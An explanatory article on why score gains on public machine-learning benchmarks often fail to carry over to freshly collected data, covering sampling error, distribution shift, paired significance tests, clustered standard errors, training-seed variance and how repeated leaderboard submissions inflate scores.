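# Why gains on a public benchmark test set can fail to carry over to new data collected the same way

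## Test scores, gains and what it means for a gain to carry over

A machine learning benchmark is a shared task with a fixed set of labelled examples that researchers use to score their models and compare them with earlier ones. When a new model scores higher than an old one, people usually infer that it will also do better on examples collected later. This inference can be wrong even if the later examples come from the same source and their collectors follow the same instructions.

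In an invented example, two classifiers (programs that assign each input to one of several classes) sort photographs of animals into ten species. Their test set holds 2,000 photographs that volunteers found on a photo-sharing site and labelled by hand. The old classifier gets 1,800 right (90.0%) and the new one 1,830 (91.5%). A year later, another team collects 2,000 more photographs from the same site, using the same search words and giving its own volunteers the same instructions. The old classifier gets 1,700 of these right (85.0%) and the new one 1,698 (84.9%).

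The 1.5-point lead has disappeared, and both scores have dropped by at least five points. The drop and the loss of the lead are separate events and can have different causes.

### Data sets, populations and scores

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. They use *training data* to fit the model's internal parameters, and *validation data* to choose settings that the fitting doesn't determine, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of the step the fitting procedure takes at each update). They use *test data* to estimate how well the finished model performs. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains why developers should leave the test data alone until they have made all their choices. They can use it to detect overfitting to the training data, but they have no further data for detecting overfitting to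 the test set itself.

In practice, according to the same chapter, people seldom discard a test set after one use. The names "validation" and "test" are also unreliable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers report results on the "validation" data and treat it as the test set. It is safer to classify a data set by how developers used its scores. A *public test set* is a set of labelled examples on which anyone can score a model repeatedly during development. A *held-out set* is one whose scores played no part in building or choosing the models being compared. The second batch of animal photographs is a held-out set for these two classifiers because both existed before it did. If somebody uses it to choose the next classifier, it is no longer a held-out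 set for that classifier.

The score here is *accuracy*, the share of examples that a model gets right. Much of the literature works with the share it gets wrong, the *loss* or error, so that an accuracy of 90% is a loss of 10%. For a model $f$ and a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$,

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i) \neq y_i\,\}.$$

Those 2,000 photographs matter mainly as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen and hypothetically infinite "super-population" of questions. This full source is the *population* $\mathcal{D}$ behind a test set. The loss on the population, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$, is the probability that $f$ mislabels a random example from it. Nobody can observe this loss directly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*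 compares it to the average height of a country, which nobody can know without measuring everybody. We can estimate the loss from the sample, and the difference between the score on the finite set and the score on the population is the *sampling error*.

NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the same two quantities in its *New Report* of February 2026, calling them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In the animal case, the new classifier has the higher benchmark accuracy, with 1,830 correct answers against 1,800, and this is certain if both classifiers always give the same output for the same photograph. The benchmark result doesn't settle whether the new classifier would also be more accurate on the wider population, because two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

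A *gain* is the new model's score minus the old model's score on the same test set. It *carries over* when the new model also leads by a similar amount on the held-out set. If a lead of 1.5 points shrinks to 0.2 on the held-out set, the new model is still ahead, but most of the gain has not carried over.

For most purposes, people want to know the gain. Miller observes that a language model's test score usually means little unless it is compared with other models' scores. Moritz Hardt goes further in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of the models. But a hospital or carmaker deciding whether a model is good enough to use still needs the score itself.

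### Three parts of a change in score

For their study of two rebuilt image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts. Write $S$ for the old set and $\mathcal{D}$ for its population, and $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the new set and the population behind that. For any one model,

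$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error on the new set}}.$$

The equation holds for any model, data and score, because it only subtracts $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ and adds them back. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies it to systems that answer questions about a passage of text. Because $L$ counts mistakes, a fall in accuracy makes the left-hand side negative. For the old animal classifier, it is 10.0 − 15.0 = −5.0 points.

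If developers fix the model before seeing any score on $S$, the adaptivity gap is only sampling error, and its size depends mostly on how many examples $S$ holds. Consulting $S$ during development adds to the gap. Suppose developers try fifty settings and keep the one that scores best on $S$. They have picked it partly because it is good and partly because it happened to suit those 2,000 photographs, so $L_S$ comes out lower than $L_{\mathcal{D}}$. This effect is called *adaptive overfitting*, and Recht and colleagues say that at the extreme it amounts to training on the test set. It can happen unintentionally, as when a researcher in Dive into Deep Learning tests one model properly, thinks of a better one, and then realises that the only available test set has already informed the work.

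The distribution gap is the difference in a model's true score between the two populations, so it doesn't depend on chance, and collecting more photographs would not change it. It is large when the populations differ in a way that the model is sensitive to. For example, the new population may contain more of the species that the model confuses, or more photographs taken at dusk. As Recht and colleagues note, a new set can contain more hard examples than the old one by accident, which is sampling error, or because the new way of sampling favours them, which is part of the distribution gap.

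The remaining term is the sampling error on the new set. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap, but textbooks also use that phrase for the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on the population, so "sampling error" is less likely to mislead. Nobody could have chosen the models by their scores on the new set, because it did not exist yet. $L_{S'}$ therefore differs from $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ only because of chance in which examples were drawn, and the difference tends to shrink as $S'$ gets larger.

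An evaluator can measure only two of the four losses in the equation, $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$. A large new test set brings $L_{S'}$ close to $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ and so nearly removes one unknown, but the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap are still added together, and there is no obvious way to separate them with a single model. Separating them cleanly takes planning when the benchmark is built. If its builders had collected twice as many examples, split them at random and withheld one half for some years, both halves would come from the same population and the distribution gap would be zero by construction. Recht and colleagues knew of no such withheld half for either of their benchmarks, so they had to collect new data.

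### The same split for a gain

The three parts of a gain follow by subtraction. Let $G_S = L_S(\text{old}) - L_S(\text{new})$ be the gain on $S$, which is positive when the new model makes fewer mistakes, and define $G_{\mathcal{D}}$, $G_{\mathcal{D}'}$ and $G_{S'}$ likewise. Writing out the equation for each model and taking one from the other gives

$$G_S - G_{S'} = (G_S - G_{\mathcal{D}}) + (G_{\mathcal{D}} - G_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (G_{\mathcal{D}'} - G_{S'}).$$

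Each term is now a difference between the two models' gaps, so whatever the gaps have in common cancels. If the new photographs are harder for both classifiers to the same degree, the distribution gap drops out of the gain, even if it is large for each classifier alone. So does the effect of an easy draw that helps both equally. Adaptive overfitting may cancel in part if the developers tuned both models on $S$ with the same effort. If they tuned only the new model on $S$, and the old one on separate validation data, the inflation in the new model's score stays in the gain. Fregonara and colleagues call such a comparison unfair for this reason.

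Suppose someone could score both animal classifiers on every photograph that each collection might have produced. In practice nobody would have these scores, so the two middle rows of the table below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Accuracy (%) on | Old classifier | New classifier | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set $S$ | 90.0 | 91.5 | +1.5 |
| Population $\mathcal{D}$ behind $S$ | 89.8 | 90.2 | +0.4 |
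| Population $\mathcal{D}'$ behind $S'$ | 85.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 |
| New set $S'$ | 85.0 | 84.9 | −0.1 |

The new classifier's accuracy fell by 6.6 points: 1.3 from the adaptivity gap, 4.8 from the distribution gap and 0.5 from sampling error on the new set. Its gain shrank by 1.6 points, of which the same three sources contributed 1.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The harder photographs in the new set therefore explain most of the fall in score but almost none of the lost gain. The new classifier is still slightly better on both populations, but the public test set exaggerated that advantage and sampling error on the new set hid it.

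Two simpler examples show that whether scores drop and whether a gain carries over are separate questions. Suppose the old model's score falls from 90% on the first test set to 80% on the second, and the new model's falls from 92% to 82%. Both lose ten points, but the two-point gain carries over in full. Now suppose the old model goes from 90% to 91% and the new model from 92% to 91%. The gain has vanished, even though the average of the two models' scores is 91% on both sets. This could happen with no distribution gap if both models' true accuracy were 91%, and the new model happened to score a point too high on the first set and the old model a point too low. It could also happen if the new population contained more of what the old model does well and less of what the new model does well.

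After the ten-point fall, the gain is the same in points but half as large as a share of the old model's errors. The new model removed two of every ten mistakes the old model made on the first set, but two of every twenty on the second. Either measure is defensible, but they give different answers when scores change a lot, so anyone who claims that a gain carried over should say which one they used. The definition of a gain above uses points.

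Fregonara and colleagues state a condition under which two models will rank in the same order on two sets from the same population. Each model's accuracy on a set is its accuracy on the population plus a bias specific to that model and that set. The models keep the same order on both sets if their accuracies on the population differ by more than their biases do on either set. In the animal case, the population accuracies differ by 0.4 points and the biases on $S$ differ by 1.1, so the condition fails.

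Even if this condition is met, the size of the gain may not carry over. If the population difference is 1.0 point and the bias differences are +0.9 on one set and −0.9 on the other, the new model still leads on both, but by 1.9 points on the first and only 0.1 on the second.

### Why the same procedure can give a different population

Two datasets collected under the same conditions can still come from different populations, and the distribution gap depends only on the populations.

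One reason is that no written procedure is complete. Recht and colleagues suspect the human labelling step most, and they list details of it that can vary, such as who the annotators are, when and where they work, how the task looks on the screen and what it pays. Many classes also lack an exact definition, so two careful annotators can disagree about whether a picture belongs. The second animal team followed the instructions exactly, but by then the site may have changed how it ranks search results, and its users may have bought better cameras.

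Some of this variation is deliberate. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) say that people who repeat a data collection expect and intend some shift in the population, because they want to know whether a model's performance depends on details that ought not to matter, such as who the annotators were. But they must hold steady the properties known to affect the score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to a second trial of a drug for an age-related disease, where researchers must match the patients' ages to those in the first trial before comparing the results.

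Matching also has a weakness when the property is hard to measure, which Engstrom and colleagues illustrate with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To draw a sample from B that matches A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the B coins that land heads every time. A fair coin does so about once in 1,024 attempts, so a pile of 10,240 would yield roughly ten. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but if flipped again they will land heads only about half the time. The same can happen with photographs if a few volunteers vote on whether each label is clear and the team keeps new photographs with the same share of votes as the old ones. If the new pool contains more unclear photographs, more of those that pass will have passed by luck.

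How much such differences matter when comparing two models is debatable. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that classifiers are often built on data from a different population than the cases they are later used on, and that this difference can outweigh one classifier's small advantage over another. He thought elaborate classifiers were more vulnerable because their final gains come from modelling fine detail, which is less likely to persist than the coarse features that simple methods already capture.

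The argument is plausible, but a change in the population, however large it is, threatens a gain only if it affects the two models unequally. Suppose the second animal team accepted blurrier photographs than the first. Both classifiers would lose accuracy, but the new one would lose its lead only if it depended more than the old one on something that blur destroys, such as the texture of fur.

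## How small a gain a test set can detect

Sampling error alone can make a gain vanish on a second test set. How likely this is for a given gain depends mainly on the number of examples and how often the two models disagree on them.

### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose that a model's accuracy on the population is $p$ and that the $n$ test examples are independent random draws. Each example is then like a toss of a coin that lands "right" with probability $p$. The *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error, or more exactly its standard deviation over all the test sets of that size that someone might have drawn:

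$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{accuracy}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the observed accuracy instead. The old animal classifier got 90% of 2,000 photographs right, so its standard error is 0.67 points. The 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy, here from 88.7% to 91.3%. Intervals computed this way contain the true accuracy for about 95% of test sets. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many photographs.

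In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly resampled the data of three classification tasks and found that the resulting spread matched this coin-toss model reasonably well.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for much smaller ones. One alternative is the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 cases. The ordinary interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

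### Comparing two models example by example

The simplest way to get a standard error for a gain is to square the two models' standard errors, add the squares and take the square root. For the animal classifiers this gives 0.92 points, so the 1.5-point gain is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

That calculation would be right for classifiers tested on separate sets of 2,000 photographs, but these two were tested on the same set, so most of the chance variation from which photographs were drawn cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares testing on separate sets to two students sitting an exam in different years, where the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier paper.

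To use this, an evaluator needs to know which photographs each classifier got right. Suppose the counts were these:

| | Old classifier right | Old classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier right | 1,770 | 60 |
| New classifier wrong | 30 | 140 |

The gain comes entirely from the 90 *discordant items*, the photographs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Write $b$ for the number that only the new model gets right (60), $c$ for the number that only the old one gets right (30), and $d = (b+c)/n$ for the discordant share (4.5%). Each photograph adds +1, −1 or 0 to the new model's lead. The average of these values is the gain $G = (b-c)/n$, and the average of their squares is $d$, so their variance is $d - G^2$. For small gains $G^2$ is negligible, and

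$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{gain}) = \sqrt{\frac{d - G^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here this comes to 0.47 points, about half the earlier figure. The 1.5-point gain is now 3.2 standard errors.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to find the same examples hard. If the animal classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 16.8% of the photographs, and the paired standard error would be 0.92 points, the same as without pairing. Miller expects even unrelated language models' scores to be positively correlated across questions, and so calls the improvement from pairing "free". Wang measured this improvement on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models was about $p(1-p)$, the same as for one model alone, so the paired standard error was smaller than the unpaired one by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.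 Two versions of one model can agree much more than these pairs did, which reduces the paired standard error further.

*McNemar's test* uses the same counts. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, traces it to Quinn McNemar in 1947 and notes that a 1998 study by Dietterich preferred it to a test that compares the two overall proportions. If two models are equally accurate on the population, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, so $b$ and $c$ should differ only as heads and tails do for a fair coin. The test statistic is

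$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which is the square of the gain divided by $\sqrt{d/n}$. Chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for calling a difference *significant*. For the animal classifiers it is $30^2/90 = 10$. With only a handful of discordant items, it is better to work out the coin-toss probability exactly.

### One clip and seven clips

The gains were much smaller in a 2018 student competition, which Gharib, Derrar and colleagues (2018) describe in *Acoustic Scene Classification*. They ran it as part of a graduate course at Tampere University of Technology in Finland. Participants sorted ten-second audio clips into 15 kinds of place, such as a tram, a library or a forest path. The test data held 1,500 clips. Teams saw their accuracy on half of these on a public leaderboard as soon as they submitted, and the organisers hid the scores on the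 other half until the end.

Afterwards the organisers tried several of the best teams' techniques on a baseline neural network and reported the public scores. The baseline alone scored 75.33%. It scored 75.47% with random erasing, which blanks out random rectangles in the training data, and 76.27% with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two clips.

Those percentages correspond to 565, 566 and 572 correct answers on 750 clips. Random erasing added one correct answer and mixup added seven. The standard error of the baseline's accuracy is 1.57 points, or about twelve clips.

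To calculate the standard error of a gain we need $d$, which can't be recovered from the scores alone. The table gives the standard error for four possible values of $d$, treating the clips as independent. Its last two columns give the chance that a network whose true advantage is 0.13 or 0.93 points would score higher on a fresh set of 750 clips, counting a tie as half. This chance is $\Phi(G/\mathrm{SE})$, where $G$ is now the true gain and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

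| Discordant share $d$ | Discordant clips | SE of gain (points) | Gain needed to exceed 1.96 SE (points) | Right sign if true gain is 0.13 | Right sign if true gain is 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 0.52 | 1.01 | 60% | 96% |
| 4% | 30 | 0.73 | 1.43 | 57% | 90% |
| 10% | 75 | 1.15 | 2.26 | 55% | 79% |
| 20% | 150 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 53% | 72% |

The one-clip gain provides almost no evidence in any row. Even if random erasing really adds 0.13 points, a new set of this size would show a gain only slightly more than half the time.

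Whether the seven-clip step is significant depends more on $d$. In an exact McNemar test, it is significant only if the two networks disagreed on nine clips or fewer, with at least eight of the nine favouring mixup. That would be remarkably close agreement for two separately trained networks that each get a quarter of the clips wrong. Wang's rule of thumb, $d \approx p(1-p)$, would put $d$ near 19%. The rule comes from language models and may not fit these networks, but the lower rows of the table look more realistic than the upper ones. The result is therefore weak evidence for mixup, and even weaker evidence that mixup is better than random erasing, since the two are only six clips apart.

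Some of the competition's other gains were much larger. Background subtraction, which removes each frequency band's average level from a clip, raised a stronger version of the baseline from 578 correct clips to 612. Even with 150 discordant clips, a lead of 34 is 2.8 standard errors.

A true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, well above the significance threshold, to have an 80% chance of giving a significant result. At $d = 10\%$, that is 3.2 points, or 24 clips. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated this minimum for the test sets of GLUE, a group of language-understanding benchmarks. For MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the test set has 1,725 pairs and the minimum was a gain of 1.62 points over the best model of the time. The average gain claimed on MRPC in the surveyed papers was 0.63 points.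 For QQP, a similar task with 390,965 test pairs, the minimum was 0.11 points and the average claimed gain was 0.36.

Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small test sets tend to exaggerate the true difference. Suppose mixup's true advantage is 0.93 points and $d$ is 10%. The observed gain would have to reach 2.26 points to be significant, and it would do so about one time in eight. Anyone who reported such a gain would overstate the advantage by a factor of at least 2.4, and should expect most of the gain to disappear on new data.

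A small gain's failure to carry over to new data is therefore weak evidence that the gain isn't real. Under the same assumptions, a network that is truly 0.93 points better than another would score higher on both halves of the competition's test data only about 62% of the time.

### Clips from the same recording

All these figures treat the 750 clips as independent draws, which makes the test set seem more precise than it is. The organisers cut the clips from recordings three to five minutes long, and a three-minute recording contains 18 ten-second clips. Clips from one recording share a location and its background noise, so a network that mistakes the first ten seconds of a tram ride for a bus will probably mistake the next ten seconds too. The organisers kept each recording within one part of the data, so a network could not train on one piece of a recording and be tested on another, but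 this doesn't make the clips within the public leaderboard independent of each other.

The standard correction is the *design effect*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

Here $m$ is the average number of clips per recording, and $\rho$ is the correlation in the model's correctness between two clips from the same recording. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\mathrm{DEFF}}$. If $\rho$ is 0, the effective sample size is the number of clips. If $\rho$ is 1, the model gets the clips in a recording either all right or all wrong, and the effective sample size is the number of recordings.

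Suppose the 750 clips came from 75 recordings, ten from each, with $\rho = 0.3$. The design effect would be 3.7, so the clips would give about the same precision as 203 independent ones. The standard error of the baseline's accuracy would rise from 1.57 to 3.03 points.

For a gain, the relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between the clip-by-clip differences (+1, 0 or −1). It may be lower, because a noisy recording whose clips both networks get wrong produces only zeros. It may also be high, since all seven of mixup's extra clips could have come from one recording that the new network happened to recognise. If $\rho$ were 0.3 here too, the lead from background subtraction would fall from 2.8 standard errors to 1.4.

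Evaluators who know which clips belong together don't have to guess $\rho$. Miller's clustered standard error for a gain uses the differences directly. If $D_i$ is the difference on clip $i$ and $\bar{D}$ is the average over all clips, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{recordings}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{recording}}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}.$$

The sum for each recording is squared, so seven extra correct clips in one recording add about 49 to the total under the square root, while one extra correct clip in each of seven recordings adds about 7.

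The correction can be large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's accuracy was 1.88 times the naive one. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28, and means that the 2,500 questions gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

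Medical data often have the same structure. For example, two scans of one patient's eyes are dependent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, consider 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which they count as 30 independent units for a claim about new patients. This is the strictest count, equivalent to assuming $\rho = 1$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 600 segments would count as 57 independent ones, which is still a very small test set.

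An effective sample size is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls using it in a formula for independent draws a "first-order heuristic" and recommends a model that includes the correlation explicitly. Anglin's simulations with several texts from each person showed that accurate intervals also require adjusting the degrees of freedom. This adjustment widens the intervals when there are few people.

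### Training the same model again

Training a neural network involves chance too. A *random seed* sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data, so changing the seed gives a slightly different network. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better, and worried that researchers who keep adjusting a model are also unknowingly searching for a lucky seed.

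Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether a lucky seed's advantage carries over to other test images. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times and scored every copy on two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set. The quarter of copies that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy, measured over the whole population of images, was only 0.03 points. A seed can produce an impressive score, as Picard found, but for a fully trained network of this kind it mostly affects which test images the network gets right.

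The paired standard error already includes most of the seed's effect, so adding a separate allowance for the seed would count the same noise twice. Jordan found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent from run to run. If they are independent, the difference between two runs of the same training recipe has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same formula as the paired standard error, where $n$ is the number of test images and $d$ is the discordant share, the fraction of images that exactly one of the two runs gets right. A standard deviation of 0.15 points per run gives 0.21 points for the difference between two runs, which corresponds to a discordant share of about 4.5% on the 10,000 test images.

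In some cases, true accuracy does vary considerably between training runs. When Jordan adapted BERT-large, a pretrained language model, to MRPC a thousand times, its true accuracy varied between runs by an estimated 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. A single run of BERT-large is therefore weak evidence about the training method, however large the test set is.

The seed is only one source of variation. Bouthillier and colleagues varied the sources one at a time on five tasks. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, and the network's starting values generally caused less than half as much. They then simulated researchers who run each method once and declare the new one better if it wins by at least as much as a typical published improvement. These researchers declared an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of meaningful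 improvements.

More recently, Fregonara and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each of several benchmarks, changing the data split, the candidate settings and the seed for each run. The standard deviation between runs was 0.21 to 0.29 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 to 1.4 on MRPC, and 1.8 to 2.7 on RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two methods run once each on separate MRPC splits would differ by nearly two points by chance alone, about three times the average gain Card and colleagues found in papers.

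Averaging over several runs reduces the variation between runs, but it can't remove the sampling error from the choice of test questions. Wang imagines two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test wouldn't change the scores, so error bars based only on reruns would have zero width. But a different set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five points.

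### What the interval leaves out

The 95% interval for the new animal classifier's gain runs from 0.6 to 2.4 points. In the previous section's invented figures, its true gain was 0.4 points on the population the test set was drawn from, so the true gain is below the interval.

An interval of this kind should miss the true gain about one time in twenty even when everything is done properly. With adaptive overfitting it will miss more often, usually by being too high, and readers can't tell from the counts of 60 and 30 how many versions the developers tried.

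The interval doesn't cover the distribution gap either, because it refers only to the population behind the public test set.

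## How repeated submissions exploit a test set, and how a leaderboard can limit it

The simplest form of adaptive overfitting is to test several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. A short calculation shows how much this inflates the score.

### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a team in the Tampere competition trains twenty variants of its network, scores each on the 750 public clips, and keeps the one with the highest score. All twenty are equally accurate on the population, and for any two of them, 6% of the clips are discordant.

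The paired standard error for two variants is $\sqrt{0.06/750}$, or 0.89 points. Each variant's sampling error has a part that it shares with the other nineteen, because the clips happen to be easy or hard for all of them, and a part of its own. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of a variant's own part. Subtracting one score from another removes the shared part and leaves two independent parts with variance $\tau^2$ each, so $2\tau^2 = d/n$ and

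$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} = 0.63 \text{ points}.$$

The shared part doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages zero over all the test sets that someone might have drawn. The winner's score is therefore too high, on average, by $\tau$ times the expected maximum of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Call the expected maximum of $k$ draws $e_k$. All $k$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging $x$ over that density gives

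$$e_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Numerical integration gives $e_{20} = 1.87$, so the winning score is about 1.2 points above the variants' true accuracy. That is nine clips, two more than mixup gained over the baseline.

| Variants tried | $e_k$ | Inflation (points) | Inflation (clips out of 750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
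| 5 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.59 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.05 | 15.4 |

The expected maximum $e_k$ grows slowly with $k$. Let $M$ be the largest of the draws $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$. For any $\lambda > 0$, $e^{\lambda M}$ is at most the sum of the $e^{\lambda Z_i}$, which has expectation $k e^{\lambda^2/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{\lambda e_k}$ is at most the expectation of $e^{\lambda M}$, so $e_k \le (\ln k)/\lambda + \lambda/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln k}$, which gives $e_k \le \sqrt{2\ln k}$.

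Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove a version that does not assume a normal distribution or any similarity between the models. It caps the average inflation of the best of $k$ models at $\sqrt{\ln(2k)/(2n)}$, which is 5.0 points for twenty models and 750 clips. The inflation in the example is much smaller because the variants make mostly the same mistakes.

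If the team compares its winner with an equally accurate baseline that somebody scored only once, the expected gain is 1.2 points on the test set and zero on a held-out set. If the team ran a McNemar test without accounting for the other nineteen variants, the winner would appear significantly better about one time in five, compared with one time in forty for a single variant.

Picking the best-scoring variant still makes sense when the variants differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, the winner's score would exceed the average variant's true accuracy by 1.67 points, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy.

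### When earlier scores shape later models

The twenty variants existed before anyone saw a score. When developers use their scores to design the next model, it is harder to bound how much the test score overstates performance on new data.

For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that at most a share $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ of possible test sets would give a score more than $\varepsilon$ away from the truth. Call these test sets misleading for that classifier. Each of $k$ fixed classifiers has its own misleading test sets, and even if none of them overlap, together they make up at most

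$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

of the possibilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this as their starting point. For 1,000 classifiers and 4,000 test examples, setting it to 5% gives an $\varepsilon$ of 3.6 points. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within 3.6 points of the truth.

The argument fails if the second classifier depends on the first one's score. With 4,000 examples there are 4,001 possible scores, and each could lead the developer to a different second classifier. The test set actually drawn may be misleading for exactly the classifier it led to. A valid bound therefore has to cover every classifier that some test set could have led to, and after $k-1$ exact scores there can be as many as $(n+1)^{k-1}$ of them. Replacing $k$ with that number turns the $\ln k$ in the error into roughly $k \ln n$, so the error grows like $\sqrt{k \ln n/(2n)}$. For 1,000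 submissions and 4,000 examples this is more than 100 points, so the bound doesn't rule out any size of error.

A bound that rules nothing out doesn't prove that anything bad can happen. Blum and Hardt gave an attack that does.

### The random-label attack

The attacker knows nothing about the task. The test set has two classes and $n$ examples, and the leaderboard shows the accuracy of any list of labels the attacker submits.

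1. Submit $k$ labellings, choosing every label by tossing a fair coin.
2. Read off the $k$ scores. With 4,000 examples they scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.79 points.
3. Reverse every label in each labelling that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.2% becomes 50.8%.
4. For each example, take the label that most of the labellings now give it, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the labellings that score below 50% in step 3. Reversing them instead makes the attack stronger, because a labelling that scores slightly below 50% is as informative as one that scores slightly above it.

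We can work out how well the final submission does by scoring each labelling +1 for every example it gets right and −1 for every example it gets wrong. The total for one random labelling has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$. After step 3 the total is never negative, and its mean is the mean absolute value of a random labelling's total, $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. Dividing by $n$ gives an average score of $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ per example. For 4,000 examples, this means a labelling is right on any given example with probability 50.63%.

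Voting adds up these leans. On one example, the $k$ votes sum to $k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$. The majority is right if the sum is positive, so

$$\text{public accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The last step holds when $k$ is well below $n$. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ arises because the signal grows with $k$, while the noise grows only with $\sqrt{k}$.

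| Random labellings submitted ($n$ = 4,000) | Best single labelling | Vote, discarding those below 50% | Vote, reversing those below 50% | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 78.8% | 50% |

Only the final submission depends on any earlier score. That one adaptive step raises the inflation from 2.6 points to more than 15, far above the 3.6-point bound for fixed classifiers.

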